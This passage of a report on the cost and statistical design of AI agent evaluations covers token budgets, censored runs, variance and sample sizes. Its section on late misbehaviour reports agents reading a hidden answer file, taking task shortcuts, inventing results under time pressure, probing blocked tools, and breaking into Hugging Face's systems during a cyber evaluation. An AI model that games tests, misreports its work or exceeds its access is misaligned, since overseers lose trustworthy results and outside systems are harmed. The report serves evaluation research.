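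AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the relationship may differ in other fields or for later models. The 20 models behind the software data came out between March 2023 and December 2025, so many were already old. Using the relationship to set a budget is also a problem because it describes the cheapest success, while a study also pays for ordinary successes and for failures. Bai and colleagues found that agents generally used more tokens on tasks every model failed than on those every model solved.

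Bai and colleagues also found a much weaker link between human time and token use. Experts had rated their 500 tasks by how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between this rating and the number of tokens was 0.32, and 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding, which covers a far wider range of task lengths. Almost all of the 500 tasks would take a developer less than four hours, and the ratings put them into only a few broad groups. A group can use human time to estimate whether a run will cost $1 or $100, but not to predict which of two tasks that would each take a developer an afternoon will cost more.

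Agents can't predict their own token use well either. When Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens they would use, the estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was never above 0.39.

### What long runs have cost

Published costs per run range from less than a dollar to thousands of dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of about $10 and a maximum below $60 for runs that could use up to 50 million tokens. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, let its agents take up to 1,000 turns. Its easier tasks cost under $1 per run on average, most of the others cost up to $20, and a few hard ones came close to $100.

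AISI concludes that the cost of a single run is manageable and that the expense comes from needing many. That is fair for a government institute, but even $10 a run is a lot for a small group. The cheating study's 2,000 short runs cost $280, including grading. The same number of agent runs at AISI's average price of $10 would cost $20,000 before grading.

Much longer runs are already possible. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The run took 14 hours and cost $251, and the rebuilt toolkit failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a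 human engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI has each model attempt 30 tasks three times, with a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. At the prices of two individual runs, $251 and $2,600, the 90 attempts would cost about $22,600 and $234,000. The actual bill for any one model could be very different, because those runs were chosen for being impressive and the 19-day run lasted longer than the leaderboard allows. The token limit doesn't narrow the range much, since reading 10 billion tokens from the cache costs $2,000 at the rate for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and $5,000 at the rate for Opus 4.8.

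### Costs beyond the tokens

Researchers usually also give an agent a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run programs without affecting anything else. Small sandboxes are cheap. In addition to charging for tokens, Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent session, or about $1 for a 14-hour run and $36 for a 19-day one. Some tasks need much larger sandboxes. A typical run in *RoboARC* takes about three hours, and the most demanding runs each reserve 16 processor cores and up to 40 gigabytes of memory, so running 100 of them at once would require 1,600 cores.

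Tasks in which the agent trains a model also require a GPU, which can cost as much as the agent. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each run had an Nvidia A100 for up to ten hours and a budget of 5 million tokens, in which output counted double and cached input counted a tenth. For a model priced like Opus 4.8, that budget costs between $25 and $63, depending on how much of it is used for output. Ten hours on an H100, a newer chip, would cost about $27 at the October market rate, including the time the chip sits idle while the agent decides what to do next.

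Grading is fairly cheap if the judge only has to read. A judge reads the 200,000-token transcript of the 200-step example once, instead of rereading it at every step, so GPT-6.2 Sol could read it for 40 cents. A transcript of 2 million tokens wouldn't fit in the context window, so the group would have to split it up or summarise it. Grading some outcomes also takes more than reading. For several tasks in which the agent builds an application, Desai and colleagues used a second agent to operate the finished application and check that it worked, so the grading was itself an agent run. Published token counts may not include grading. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, leave the judge's tokens out of theirs.

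Long runs also have more time to crash. Desai and colleagues analysed 746 failed runs and found that in 141 the software had broken down before the agent took a step. Those failures wasted few tokens, but a crash near the end of a run can waste nearly a full run's worth of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single reply took longer than 90 minutes.

The risk grows quickly with length. Suppose a run has a 1% chance per hour of crashing and has to start again from the beginning each time. If r is the crash rate per hour and T the length of the run in hours, the expected time to finish is

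(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

For a 14-hour run this gives about 15 hours, so crashes add very little. For a 19-day run it gives about 9,500 hours, or more than a year. Runs of that length are practical only if the scaffold regularly saves its state and can resume after a failure.

Finally, someone has to read at least some of the transcripts. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues usually tried it with three agent runs, and reviewers read the logs to see whether the agent or a flaw in the task caused each failure. Automated analysis can't entirely replace this review. In 79 of the 746 failed runs, the transcript contained too little evidence to explain the failure confidently.

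A transcript of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of it is program output that a reader can skim, but even two hours of a researcher's time, at $50 an hour, would cost far more than the run did. Checking 5% of the 2,000 runs in the cheating study at two hours each would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

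## What happens when runs are cut short to save money?

The simplest way to limit the cost of a long run is to set a token budget and have the scaffold stop any run that reaches it. Most studies then score the stopped run as a failure, although the agent may have been one step from finishing. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the researcher knows the agent hadn't succeeded when the run stopped, but not whether it would have succeeded later.

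Reasoning models can run out of tokens too. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes three attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at the same number-theory question. One run reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens and another a wrong one after 3,032. The third was still testing small primes when it hit the limit of 4,096. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, no run would have finished, and the usual scoring would have given the model zero.

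Leaving out the unfinished runs can overstate a model's accuracy, because the runs that finish early are often the ones on easy questions. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 45 end with a right answer, 5 end with a wrong one, and 50 don't finish. The model's accuracy is 90% among the finished runs and 45% overall. With unlimited tokens, it could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Readers can work out that range if a group reports all three counts.

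### Why more runs don't help

Shorter runs free up money for more runs, which reduce random error. But cutting runs short also biases the results, and adding more runs doesn't reduce that bias. Suppose an agent would complete 40% of a set of tasks if left alone, but completes only 25% within the budget. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% ± 8.5 points. With 10,000 runs, it narrows to about 25% ± 0.85 points, but its center is still 15 points below 40%. The 25% estimate is correct only as a measure of what the agent can do within that budget.

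The bias is also uneven, because a token budget cuts off the longest tasks first and still gives the agent a full attempt at the short ones. In AISI's cyber tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the bias is expensive to remove.

### How much larger budgets reveal

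McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest test of this bias, using seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though not every model on every benchmark. In their main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback from the scaffold on whether its answers were correct, and five times without. Models could submit repeatedly. A run ended when the model was told its answer was correct, used up its tokens, or kept submitting equivalent answers.

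The researchers didn't need a separate experiment for each budget. They noted how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, this gives

success rate at budget t = runs that had succeeded by t tokens ÷ all runs

One set of long runs therefore gives results for every smaller budget, as long as agents don't pace themselves according to their budget. The table compares the larger budgets with those typical of published evaluations, using the top of the range where published budgets varied. Gains are averages across the six models.

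| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
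| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points comes from only 12 tasks, so it amounts to about 1.4 tasks.

Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from extra guesses. The gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Even without feedback, a run counted as solved if any of its answers, up to a limit of 999, was correct, so someone who needs a single answer wouldn't get the full benefit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

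On HealthBench, a budget over 600 times larger made almost no difference, because nearly every run ended when the model kept repeating itself, not when it ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all 10 million tokens, and all six models were still improving at that point. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 cyber tasks with 50 million tokens per run were also still improving at the limit. On the seventh benchmark, the 20-hour cyber exercise The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the limit.

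In a later blog post, AISI reported a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25% across Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The two results are compatible because the blog post starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, whereas the paper starts from 7.3 million and 16 million, and most of the improvement apparently happens between 1 million tokens and those larger budgets. The blog post's figure is probably more relevant to outside groups, since a group short of money is more likely to stop its runs at 1 million tokens than at 16 million.

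A fixed budget also tends to limit newer models' performance more than older ones'. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors did. A comparison at a low budget would therefore understate how much the newer models had improved on the older ones. The models on sale now are newer than any in the study, so a tight budget may limit them even more.

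Testing at this depth limits the number of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 per benchmark, including 100 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. The 12 from FrontierMath are public problems, so access may have limited that number more than cost did. The main experiment still took nearly 24,000 runs. Running ten models five times on each of the 71 cyber tasks added 3,550. AISI has reported an average cost of about $10 for runs with the same token limit. At that rate, the cyber runs alone would cost around $35,000, or $3,500 per model.

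### Time horizons

The bias looks larger when researchers express results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. That rate is usually 50%, but AISI used 80% for its cyber tasks. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

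The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among frontier models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that seemed to double every five months on the small budget would double about every three months on the large one. Anyone using the cheaper tests to forecast when models will become dangerous would underestimate both their current abilities and how fast they are improving.

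These figures may not apply to other kinds of work. Agents can often tell whether a cyber attack has worked, which helps them use extra tokens productively. AISI points out that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software tasks. It also says its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

### Choosing a budget by cost per success

A group that can't afford 50 million tokens per run needs some way to choose a smaller number. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that could help:

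cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already reached a dead end. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and suggest looking for the budget that minimizes the cost per success.

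Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success can underestimate an agent's capability, so AISI is too generous when it writes that finding this point can "maximise capability estimation without overspending". Suppose runs cost an average of $1 and succeed 4% of the time on a small budget, $3 and 20% on a medium one, and $10 and 30% on a large one. The cost per success is $25, $15 and about $33. A group following this rule would choose the medium budget and report a success rate of 20% for an agent that can reach 30%. In general, cost per success is lowest where one more success costs as much as the average so far. Larger budgets still produce additional successes, but each costs more than that average.

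Cost per success is a good guide to whether an attack is worth attempting, since an attacker may need only one success and will care about its price. But it is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it can't be calculated when no run succeeds. To find the point where cost per success is lowest, a group also has to pay for some runs beyond that point.

A limit that greatly reduces the tokens used per success can also hide many successes. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested budgets in a randomised experiment in which two open-weight models fixed bugs in short programs. In the main comparison, a limit of about 1,500 tokens reduced tokens per solved task nearly twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179. It also lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5%, a loss of more than a quarter of the successes.

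Telling the agent about its budget didn't help. With the limit in force, the success rate was 57.9% when the instructions stated the budget and 60.7% when they contained an unrelated sentence of the same length. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6.2 to +0.7 percentage points, so any benefit is small. The experiment used small models on tiny tasks, and a frontier agent might plan better. Nabi and colleagues had intended to test a frontier model on full-sized software projects but couldn't afford to.

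### Telling unfinished runs from failures

Readers could allow for censoring if studies reported it, but most don't. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing, including those that didn't mention the distinction. The count rises to 90 if partial and unclear cases are added. When a second person checked a sample, agreement on this kind of question was only moderate, so the exact number is uncertain, but it is clearly a large majority. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar gap in reports of benchmark results, where 42 of 61 sources gave no token budget.

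Success rates are harder to interpret when some runs are cut short, because it is unclear how those runs would have ended. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested the model Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 problems, three times under each of six combinations of step and token limits. The model failed 71 of the 540 attempts, and in 59 of those failures a limit had stopped the run. Its success rate was 87%, but it would have been 98% if every stopped run had succeeded.

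In the same experiment, the model solved 21 problems in one round and 27 in each of the other two, even though the limits were identical. A group that tested each budget only once could have mistaken this chance difference for a benefit of more tokens.

Rerunning only the stopped runs is a fairly cheap way to check whether the cut-off biased the results. *Agent in a Bottle* asked whether agents could package their own abilities into a cheaper tool. In 48 of 60 runs, the tool did clearly worse than the underlying model answering directly. The budget had stopped 21 of the runs, so the researchers repeated those without the cut-off. The count fell only from 48 to 47, which is good evidence that the budget wasn't responsible for the main result.

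An agent that keeps hitting its token limit may be stuck. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model's failures on a set of cyber tasks came when it ran out of tokens. The report compared success rates at several simulated budgets and concluded that the model was probably wasting its tokens. That is plausible, but the largest budget was 5 million tokens, and AISI has seen agents solve cyber tasks only after 10 million.

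Judges can run out of tokens as well. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used several judges to check the reasoning behind answers to mathematics problems, and a solution passed only if a majority approved it. A judge that used all its tokens thinking gave no verdict, so a solution could fail without any judge rejecting it. To see how much this could affect the scores, the study recalculated them with every unfinished verdict counted as an approval.

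Statistical methods for censored data can use unfinished runs properly, but only if the stopping rule doesn't depend on how a run is going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts runs that reached a step limit fixed in advance and excludes those that ended because the software couldn't read the agent's output. By the same reasoning, saving money by stopping runs that look hopeless makes the remaining data harder to interpret. If every run has the same limit, the data don't directly show what happens beyond it.

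### Misbehaviour that appears late

In a study of misbehaviour, a tight budget can make a model look better behaved than it is. If the scaffold stops a run before the agent cheats, the run counts as honest. Stopping runs early can also make a difference between two conditions harder to detect. If half of the tampering in each condition of the cheating study came after the cut-off, the measured rates would be 6% and 9% instead of 12% and 18%, and the study's power would fall from 76% to about 44%.

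Bouke gives a formula for how the risk builds up. Let e be the probability, at each step, that the agent does something outside its permitted limits, and h the probability that the run ends at that step for any reason, including such an act. If both stay constant, the probability of a violation within K steps is

(e ÷ h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

If an agent has a 1% chance of a violation and a 1% chance of completing the task at each step, the combined chance, h, is 2%. The probability of a violation is then 9% in a run cut off after 10 steps and 43% in one cut off after 100. The 10-step figure would be lower if agents were less likely to misbehave early in a run.

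There is a little direct evidence that short runs can miss bad behavior. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and access to a hidden file containing the answer. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first used the file. After that, they almost always used it again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed much of this cheating. But the result covers only Wordle and one loophole, with 20 runs per model, and two other models never cheated.

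Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models chains of one to seven linked tasks that offered shortcuts. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five, to an average of 8.1%. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so that average represents about five chains out of 65. The rise may also not be due to length, because the fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. Whatever the cause, a group that stops runs after the fourth task to save money will miss the task where agents are most tempted to cheat.

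Evidence from larger tasks is less direct. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew with program size. Some of that gap could come from cheating, but large programs also fail hidden tests because of honest mistakes.

A real incident in 2026 gives a stronger reason for concern about cutting runs short. During an OpenAI cyber evaluation, agents set up an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. As Bouke reads OpenAI's chart, almost no agents used the board at the three lowest effort settings, but about 7% did at the highest. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. A tight budget would be most likely to end runs early on those tasks. Another study in Bouke's review found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs at low or maximum effort. But its scaffold blocked the forbidden tools,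 and the agents probed the rules more at maximum effort.

None of these studies gave identical agents different token budgets and compared how often they misbehaved. Bouke proposes such an experiment as future work. Until someone runs it, we can only guess the size of the bias, and even its direction is uncertain, because a tight limit could also provoke cheating. One model in Thaman's study invented its results and wrote, "Given time constraints, I should prioritize producing a valid submission." All 13 models in that study cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, which had tighter time and memory limits but were also harder in other ways. A limit can only provoke cheating in this way if it is visible to the agent, and 90 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's review don't report whether it was.

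## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

The cheating study's interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points is correct only if the 500 runs in each condition are independent. They aren't, because each condition has ten runs on each of 50 tasks, and a model cheats much more often on some tasks than on others. Accounting for this changes the interval and therefore the number of runs the group has to buy.

### Two sources of random error

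Chance affects the measured rate in two ways. The group may have picked tasks that invite more cheating than most, and the model may have cheated more often on those tasks than it usually would. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula that separates the two:

variance of the score = (1/N) × (σ_b² + μ_w/R)

- N is the number of tasks, and R is the number of runs on each task.
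- σ_b² measures how much the tasks differ. Each task has its own probability p that the model cheats on it, and σ_b² is the variance of p across tasks.
- μ_w measures how much the model's behaviour varies on a single task. It is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero for a task where the model always or never cheats, and highest where it cheats half the time.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

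Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks in a set and 10% of the time on the other half. Then the variance between tasks, σ_b², is 0.16, and the average variance within a task, μ_w, is 0.09. With 100 tasks and one run on each, the standard error is 5.0 points. Five runs on each task reduce it to 4.2 points, and adding more runs on the same tasks can't reduce it below 4.0. Spending the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2 points.

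A group that runs one scenario a thousand times will measure the rate in that scenario very precisely. But if the rate averages 10% across scenarios and the variance between scenarios, σ_b², is 0.027, the group's estimate of that average will have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, no matter how many times it runs the one scenario.

### The tasks tested or tasks in general?

Sometimes only the tasks in the test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. The choice of questions then adds no error, so σ_b² drops out and the variance is μ_w/(NR). The group can reduce this variance as far as its budget allows by running more repeats.

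A safety study usually asks how a model behaves on tasks in general, not just whether it cheats on these 50 programming tasks. The group therefore has to treat its tasks as a sample from a larger population, so σ_b² stays in the formula. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that even knowing an agent's exact success rate on every task in a benchmark leaves uncertainty about the tasks outside it. Extra runs also can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

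How much this matters depends on the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation:

ρ = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + μ_w)

Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the cheating study, and the model tends to cheat most on the same tasks whether or not it is watched, with a correlation of 0.8 between the tasks' true cheating rates in the two conditions. Both numbers are invented, but they illustrate how different the conclusions from the same 1,000 runs of one model can be.

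| What the group assumes | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Only these 50 tasks matter | 2.3 to 9.7 |
| The tasks are a sample, and each task is compared with itself across conditions | 0.9 to 11.1 |
| The tasks are a sample, and the analysis ignores that both conditions share them | −2.5 to 14.5 |

The original interval is too wide for a claim about these 50 tasks and too narrow for a claim about programming tasks in general. The study's power for the general claim is about 64%, compared with the 76% calculated earlier.

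Zhou and colleagues found much larger discrepancies in real data when they ran GPT-4.1 five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating the 495 runs as independent gave a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for those 99 problems alone.

### Why two large studies give different advice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score changes through chance alone. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real software issues. They tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Each of the 12 combinations went through all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst passes ranged from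 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Scores varied at least as much with the temperature set to 0, although that setting should in theory make a model write the same thing every time. Small numerical differences in the computation still change an occasional token, and two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. Temperature 0 also changed what the study was measuring. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

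Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Repeated runs average out the variation within each task, but lowering the temperature can turn it into variation between tasks, which more runs don't reduce. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will answer correctly every time at temperature 0, and it will always get wrong a question it used to answer correctly 40% of the time.

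For planning a comparison of two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues derive the number of passes each agent needs:

passes = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from one pass to the next, and Δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ. The median σ in their data is 1.5 points. At that value, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

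A pass is 500 runs, so detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9,000 runs, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36,000. At $10 a run, those comparisons would cost $90,000 and $360,000. Open-weight models can be far cheaper to run. Bjarnason and colleagues did 40,000 runs on their own hardware in about 3,500 GPU-hours. That would come to roughly 24 cents a run even at October's market rate for the H100, a newer GPU than the ones they used.

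Zhou and colleagues see much less value in repeats. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, running each problem five times with each of two versions of the instructions, for 15,840 runs in total. They calculated that unlimited repeats could narrow the 95% interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repeats had little variation to average out.

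The sample was also too small to rank the models. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate with 95% confidence, despite 495 runs per model with each version of the instructions. More problems would have helped much more than more runs, but new problems cost money too. Zhou and colleagues therefore give a formula for the best number of runs per problem:

R* = √(μ_w × c_p ÷ (σ_b² × c_g))

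Here c_p is the cost of obtaining one more problem and c_g is the cost of one run. In their data, μ_w was about 0.28 times σ_b². Suppose a researcher who earns $50 an hour takes two hours to write and check a task. If each run costs 12 cents, R* is about 15. If each run costs $10, R* is 1.7, so the group should run each task once or twice. If good tasks are already available free, it is best to run each one once until the tasks run out.

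A group doesn't need to use exactly R*, the best number of runs per problem. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem would widen the interval by only 1.3% if R* were 16, and by 9% if it were 1.6. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, mainly because a group can't estimate μ_w and σ_b² separately with only one.

The two studies give different advice because Bjarnason and colleagues hold their 500 tasks fixed, while Zhou and colleagues mostly treat their problems as a sample. Bjarnason and colleagues' σ measures the scatter between passes through the same tasks. The variance between tasks, σ_b², doesn't enter their calculation, so extra passes are the only way to gain precision. When the problems are treated as a sample, differences between them dominate the error.

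The value of repeats seems to depend on the agent as well as the question. When each pass runs every task once, μ_w = N × σ², so μ_w can be estimated from the scatter between passes. For DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, which solved 34.4% of the tasks with a σ of 1.5 points, μ_w is about half of the total variance. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the interval for tasks in general by about 29%, twice as much as for the median model on LeetCode. For Devstral-2, in the other scaffold, they would narrow it by only 14%. These are rough estimates from ten passes each, but because the value of repeats appears to vary this much, a group should measure it in a pilot instead of using a number from either study.

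Most safety studies compare two conditions on the same tasks, so repeated runs are more valuable than Zhou's figures for single scores imply. If a task is hard in both conditions, its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. Wang measured the remaining error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the models' output usually contributed more to it than the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from random output. Averaging 36 answers per task would have cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

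The cheating study compares a model with itself under slightly different instructions, which is at least as close a match. Bjarnason's advice to repeat runs is probably better for that kind of study, provided the group already has a varied set of tasks.

### What a five-point difference costs

Suppose a group wants to know whether an instruction raises an agent's rate of cheating from 10% to 15%. If every run is independent, the number of runs needed in each condition is

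n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. This gives about 680 runs per condition, or 1,360 in total. At $10 a run, AISI's average for its cyber tasks, the comparison costs $13,600. As a check on the formula, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, gives about 356 trials per condition for telling 60% from 70%. The formula above gives 353, and the small gap comes from a slightly different approximation.

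The table shows the total cost of telling a 10% rate from several higher rates. The 14-cent run is the short one from the original cheating study, and its cost includes grading. The $251 run is the 14-hour MirrorCode run by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition | At $0.14 a run | At $10 a run | At $251 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | $1,075 | $76,800 | $1.9 million |
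| 10% and 15% | 680 | $190 | $13,600 | $341,000 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | $56 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% and 30% | 60 | $17 | $1,200 | $30,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs roughly four times as much. These figures are for one model under two conditions, so testing a second model doubles them. When rates are near zero, detecting the same proportional change takes more runs. For example, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 runs per condition.

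At $10 per run, $1,000 buys 100 runs, or 50 per condition. With a baseline cheating rate of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is 22 percentage points, an increase to about 32%. If the instruction doubled the cheating rate to 20%, the study would miss the effect about 70% of the time.

A study this small can also overstate the differences it detects. With 50 runs per condition, a difference is statistically significant only if it is around 14 points or more. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, the real difference is 5 points, so any significant increase will be overstated by a factor of nearly three or more. Other groups may then plan studies around the inflated figure and choose samples that are much too small.

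### Clustering and pairing

The 680 runs per condition have to be independent, which in practice means 680 different tasks. Few groups have that many, so they repeat the tasks they have. Runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, and each repeat adds less information than a run on a new task. With R runs per task, the required number of runs rises by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ

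With ten runs per task and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. If each condition uses its own tasks, the group needs about 2,530 runs per condition, and the cost rises from $13,600 to $50,600. At a ρ of 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found for code, the cost would be about $105,000.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity between runs of the same task. When every task has the same number of runs, a research group can average each task's runs, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of tasks. This treats 50 tasks with ten runs each as 50 observations instead of 500. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives the same advice for agents.

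Clusters can also be groups of related tasks. Miller's largest example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 that came from treating the questions as independent.

Safety researchers often create tasks by rewording a few basic scenarios, which makes scores depend more on which scenarios they chose. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect using school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Between samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect is weaker when tasks from the same source are less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects,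 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

Qiu also found that a group may be able to estimate such effects without paying for a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, public results from three earlier agents predicted how much the choice of two projects would increase the error for a typical new agent, with a median prediction error of 1%. But this works only if someone has published results for each task, and individual agents varied a good deal around the typical one.

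Pairing lowers the cost again. The group uses the same tasks in both conditions, subtracts each task's rate in one condition from its rate in the other, and analyses the differences. Miller's formula for the number of tasks, written in the notation used above, is

N = 7.85 × (ω² + (μ_A + μ_B)/R) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference we want to detect, and μ_A and μ_B are the values of μ_w in the two conditions. The new term, ω², measures how much the effect varies between tasks. If being unwatched raised the probability of cheating by exactly five percentage points on every task, ω² would be zero.

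The next table shows both designs for comparing 10% with 15%, again with ρ at 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8 between the tasks' true rates in the two conditions. Runs cost $10 each. The last column adds $100 for writing each task.

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks per condition, unpaired | Cost of runs, unpaired | Tasks, paired | Cost of runs, paired | Paired, including tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
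| 1 | 680 | $13,600 | 521 | $10,400 | $62,500 |
| 3 | 364 | $21,800 | 203 | $12,200 | $32,500 |
| 10 | 253 | $50,600 | 91 | $18,200 | $27,300 |

Pairing cuts the cost of runs by about a quarter with one run per task, and by nearly two thirds with ten runs per task. One run per task is cheapest if the tasks already exist, but if the group has to write them, the cheapest paired design uses about seven runs per task and costs $26,900 in total. Pairing removes much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, so it becomes reasonable to use fewer tasks and run each one more often.

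Published measurements suggest that such savings are realistic, at least for tests of ability. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on the same questions. If the two models' scores vary equally, pairing cuts the required number of questions by 30% to 70%. In Wang's example, which uses the 164 programming questions in HumanEval, a difference between two models would typically have to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per question.

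The same savings may not hold for misbehaviour, because Wang's data all come from tests of correctness. An instruction might provoke cheating on a few tasks and have no effect on the rest, which would make ω² large. Pairing also helps a very small study only slightly. Under the table's assumptions, the $1,000 budget can distinguish a 10% rate from one of 32% without pairing, and would distinguish it from one of about 29% with pairing. But pairing requires no extra runs when a group has already run the same tasks in both conditions, so the group has no good reason to leave it out of the analysis.

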